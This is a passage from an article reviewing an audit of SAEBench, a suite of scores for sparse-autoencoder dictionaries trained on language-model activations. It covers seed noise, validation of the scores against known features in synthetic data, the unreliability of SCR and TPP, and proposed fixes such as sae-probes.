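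$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{version}}}{V_{\text{version}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. In the real data, only seven of the 34 measures exceeded 0.20. Chanin groups four of them as reconstruction measures: reconstruction error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, and the fraction of latents that ever fire, although the last only counts live latents. The other three were sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL disentanglement. The spliced-in loss reached only 0.16, so the result doesn't hold for every proxy metric.

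For nine of the 34 measures, including SCR and TPP at 10 latents, each seed produced a different best version. If all four versions were equally good, this would happen about three times in eight, so nine cases are no more than chance would give, as Chanin acknowledges. Still, on these measures, someone who trained each version once would have reported a winner that depended on the seed.

The scores agree only weakly on close variants for the same reason. Their average rank correlation is 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four very different dictionaries. Rankings can conflict even within one test. Default probing with one latent and with ten latents ranked the Matryoshka versions in partly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.4.

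### Scoring dictionaries against known features

A steady score could still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 dictionaries of 4,096 latents on *SynthSAEBench*'s artificial data, using five designs at seven values of L0. He measured how well each recovered the true features, using the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) for directions and F1 for when latents fire. He also built a perfect dictionary, which contains the 4,096 most common true features and outputs their exact values.

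He then made artificial versions of the tests. A probing task asks whether a certain feature, or a combination such as "feature 12 or feature 123", is present. TPP uses four sibling features from one family tree in place of four professions, and SCR uses two features from different trees in place of profession and gender. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so neither could take part. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the two measures of truth, across the 35 trained dictionaries:

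| Test | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for one feature, 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Probing for combinations, 16 latents | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Probing scores agree well with the ground truth, but they stop distinguishing dictionaries long before the dictionaries are perfect. Probes using 16 latents identified single features with over 99% accuracy for nearly every trained dictionary, even though the dictionaries' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

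At its standard setting of 10 latents, TPP doesn't correlate with MCC and correlates negatively with F1. As a control, Chanin ran TPP on rare features that a dictionary of this size isn't expected to contain. A good score shouldn't correlate with dictionary quality on those features, but TPP correlated with MCC more strongly there (0.42 to 0.75) than on the features the dictionaries should have learned.

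SCR does track the ground truth at 10 latents, and more closely than one-latent probing does on F1. But it scored the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones, probably because it removes a fixed number of latents. A perfect dictionary may represent the unwanted attribute with only one latent, so removing ten also deletes nine others, some of which the classifier may need. A worse dictionary that spreads the attribute over ten latents loses only that attribute. The same effect would explain why SCR tends to give better dictionaries lower scores when it removes 50 latents or more.

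Chanin also varied the artificial data, for instance by halving how often features occur, and found that SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because each variation had only five trained dictionaries, and two unrelated rankings of five items often correlate at 0.5 or −0.5 by chance. Probing's correlation with MCC was 0.00 on one variation. TPP, which had failed on the original data, correlated at 0.65 to 0.77 on the variations, but those figures include the perfect dictionary and three deliberately broken ones, which are easy to rank.

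### Why a steady score can still be wrong

Reconstruction error is the steadiest measure in the audit for reasons that have little to do with the quality of latents. It averages over many activations, and no judge or probe adds noise. Training also reduces it directly, so it is bound to improve as training goes on. Chanin notes that any arbitrary but repeatable function of the latents would pass the tests for noise and for telling dictionaries apart. Dictionary size, for example, never changes between runs and perfectly separates large dictionaries from small ones, but nobody would rank designs by it.

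Noise limits how valid a score can be. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with the truth can't exceed the square root of the share of its variance that repeats across measurements. If a quarter of the variance repeats, the correlation is at most 0.5. A perfectly repeatable score can still have any correlation with the truth, from −1 to 1. This limit is high for reconstruction error, but its validity can be much lower. In Korznikov and colleagues' test on data with known features, BatchTopK explained most of the variance but recovered almost none of the features.

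For the Matryoshka versions, two scores disagree even though each is consistent across seeds, so repeating the measurements can't settle which is right. The versions ranked in the same order by reconstruction error for all three seeds, with one nested level per step the best and four the worst. On the five-latent version of sae-probes, two levels scored best for every seed.

Even sae-probes doesn't detect wrong decoder directions. Chanin showed this by keeping a real dictionary's encoder and shuffling its decoder directions among the latents, so that each latent fired on the same tokens as before but had an unrelated direction. Both probing scores and the automated interpretability score stayed the same, because they use only the latents' activity. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and TPP and SCR fell to about zero. If researchers drop SCR and TPP, RAVEL is the only one of the audited downstream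 scores that would detect wrong directions, which matter to anyone who wants to steer a model or edit its activations.

He also scored a dictionary with random weights and the same L0 as the trained one. It got 0.745 on sae-probes and the trained dictionary got 0.881, so only about 0.14 of the trained dictionary's score reflects what it learned.

### What remains of SAEBench's conclusions

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues used both heavily, and without them some of their conclusions are narrower:

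| SAEBench conclusion | Scores it relied on | Without SCR and TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka leads despite weaker reconstruction | Absorption, RAVEL, probing, SCR, TPP | Leads on absorption, RAVEL and, narrowly, probing |
| ReLU trails newer designs | Loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP | Still trails on three scores |
| Larger dictionaries separate concepts less cleanly | Absorption, SCR, TPP | Rests on absorption |
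| Matryoshka gets better at separating concepts as it grows | Mainly SCR | Mostly unsupported, since its absorption gets slightly worse |

Matryoshka therefore keeps three of its five leads, and its lead on absorption is by far the largest. Bussmann and colleagues found an absorption rate about a tenth of BatchTopK's, a gap too large for any plausible amount of noise to explain. But the audit didn't cover the absorption score. The score also measures one fault on one kind of concept, and Matryoshka's training was designed to prevent that fault.

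Matryoshka's lead on RAVEL is the best evidence that its directions separate concepts more cleanly in general. RAVEL has little scoring noise and passed the test with shuffled directions, but nobody has checked it against known features.

Matryoshka's lead on probing is its weakest, because it is small and the default one-latent test is the noisiest of the probing scores. But Bussmann and colleagues report that Matryoshka beat BatchTopK at all five values of L0. If the two designs were equally good and the noise were independent across those values, one or the other would win all five only about one time in sixteen.

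Support also comes from outside the suite. Matryoshka recovered the known features best in *SynthSAEBench*'s comparison, but not in the one by Korznikov and colleagues.

Dropping SCR entirely may be too strict for this question. Karvonen and colleagues based their main SCR results on 20 removed latents, and at that setting SCR still correlated positively with the truth in the artificial data. Matryoshka's 30–40% lead in their results was also much larger than SCR's noise. SCR is a poor guide to small differences between similar dictionaries, but a gap that large is still some evidence of a real difference. The case for TPP is weaker, because at 20 latents it was noisy enough to hide most differences.

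The audit therefore weakens the case against using the frontier to rank designs, but doesn't overturn it. At least one design with a lower frontier curve does better on absorption and RAVEL, and probably on probing. The broader claim, that the frontier is a poor guide to how well dictionaries separate concepts, rested partly on two tests that researchers can't rely on for close comparisons.

### Scores for single latents

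The automated interpretability score has low noise only when it is averaged over many latents. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) examined the scores of individual latents in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one step of the procedure at a time: the text collection, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the descriptions, or the wording of the descriptions. They then calculated the fraction of the variance in scores that came from lasting differences between latents. A fraction of 1 would mean that every latent kept its score.

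For the test most like SAEBench's, rewording the descriptions gave 0.82 and 0.93 on the two models, while drawing new passages from the same texts gave only 0.18 and 0.07. The ten best-scoring latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as often as expected by chance. But the average over all latents on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different text collections.

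The two audits are consistent. Chanin averaged over 1,000 latents, which shrinks independent noise by a factor of about 32. Two dictionaries' averages are therefore comparable if the procedure is identical, but a list of a dictionary's most interpretable latents from a single run is unreliable. Comparing averages from different papers is risky because van der Ben and colleagues found that choices in the procedure together accounted for more of the variation than the dictionary's design. Some of that variation is legitimate, since a latent for program code should score differently on Wikipedia. But they also found unstable scores between two collections of general web text, where that explanation doesn't apply.

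A similar problem affects tests that remove one latent and measure how much the model's predictions change. A latent fires on many tokens, and researchers usually measure at the token where it fires most strongly. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that this token depends on the dictionary being tested. He trained six dictionaries from the same starting weights, each with one change, such as a lower learning rate or half the L0, so that each latent could be compared with its counterparts in the others. The same latent fired most strongly on the same token in two dictionaries only 13.9% of the time, against 3.5% by chance.

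When each dictionary used its own tokens, 7.6% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B looked like real disagreement about what particular latents do. When Noël measured all six dictionaries on the same tokens, the disagreement was indistinguishable from zero. In Gemma-3-1B, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4% of the variance. The fix is one line of code that picks tokens where the latent fires in every dictionary. SCR and TPP remove groups of latents, so this result doesn't explain their failures.

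### Repairs and the limits of the audit

The most promising fix is sae-probes, which SAEBench's maintainers added after publication. It uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected, whereas the default test draws its 35 tasks from five datasets, so an odd dataset has less weight in the average. It also chooses the strength of each probe's penalty by cross-validation (fitting the probe on part of the training data and checking it on the rest), which can reduce the effect of a badly chosen penalty on the score.

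On the 65,000-latent Gemma Scope dictionary, the one-latent score had a standard deviation of 0.001 with sae-probes and 0.009 with the default test. The reduction was smaller on the other three dictionaries, and on the Llama one the standard deviation was 0.003 with both tests. With five latents, sae-probes had a lower standard deviation on all four dictionaries, but only by 0.001 to 0.003.

Chanin suggests applying the same ideas to the other scores, with more datasets, more careful probe training, and a repeatable way of choosing which latents to test. Another obvious fix is to train with several seeds. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* had adopted much of this by October 2026, reporting the 113 probing tasks and RAVEL with standard deviations over five training runs. However, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, from November 2026,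 still uses the default 35 probing tasks along with SCR and TPP.

The audit's training experiments used one layer of one language model, and its comparison of very different dictionaries used a single training run of each. It used three seeds, the minimum, to split the variance of the Matryoshka versions, so the individual shares are imprecise. Those versions also trained on only 300 million tokens and may not have finished learning. The artificial tests imitate SAEBench's tests but don't reproduce them, and they use one kind of artificial data, which Chanin helped design. He also cautions that a score that passed every check could still be biased on real language models, and that nobody can measure this bias without knowing the models' true features.
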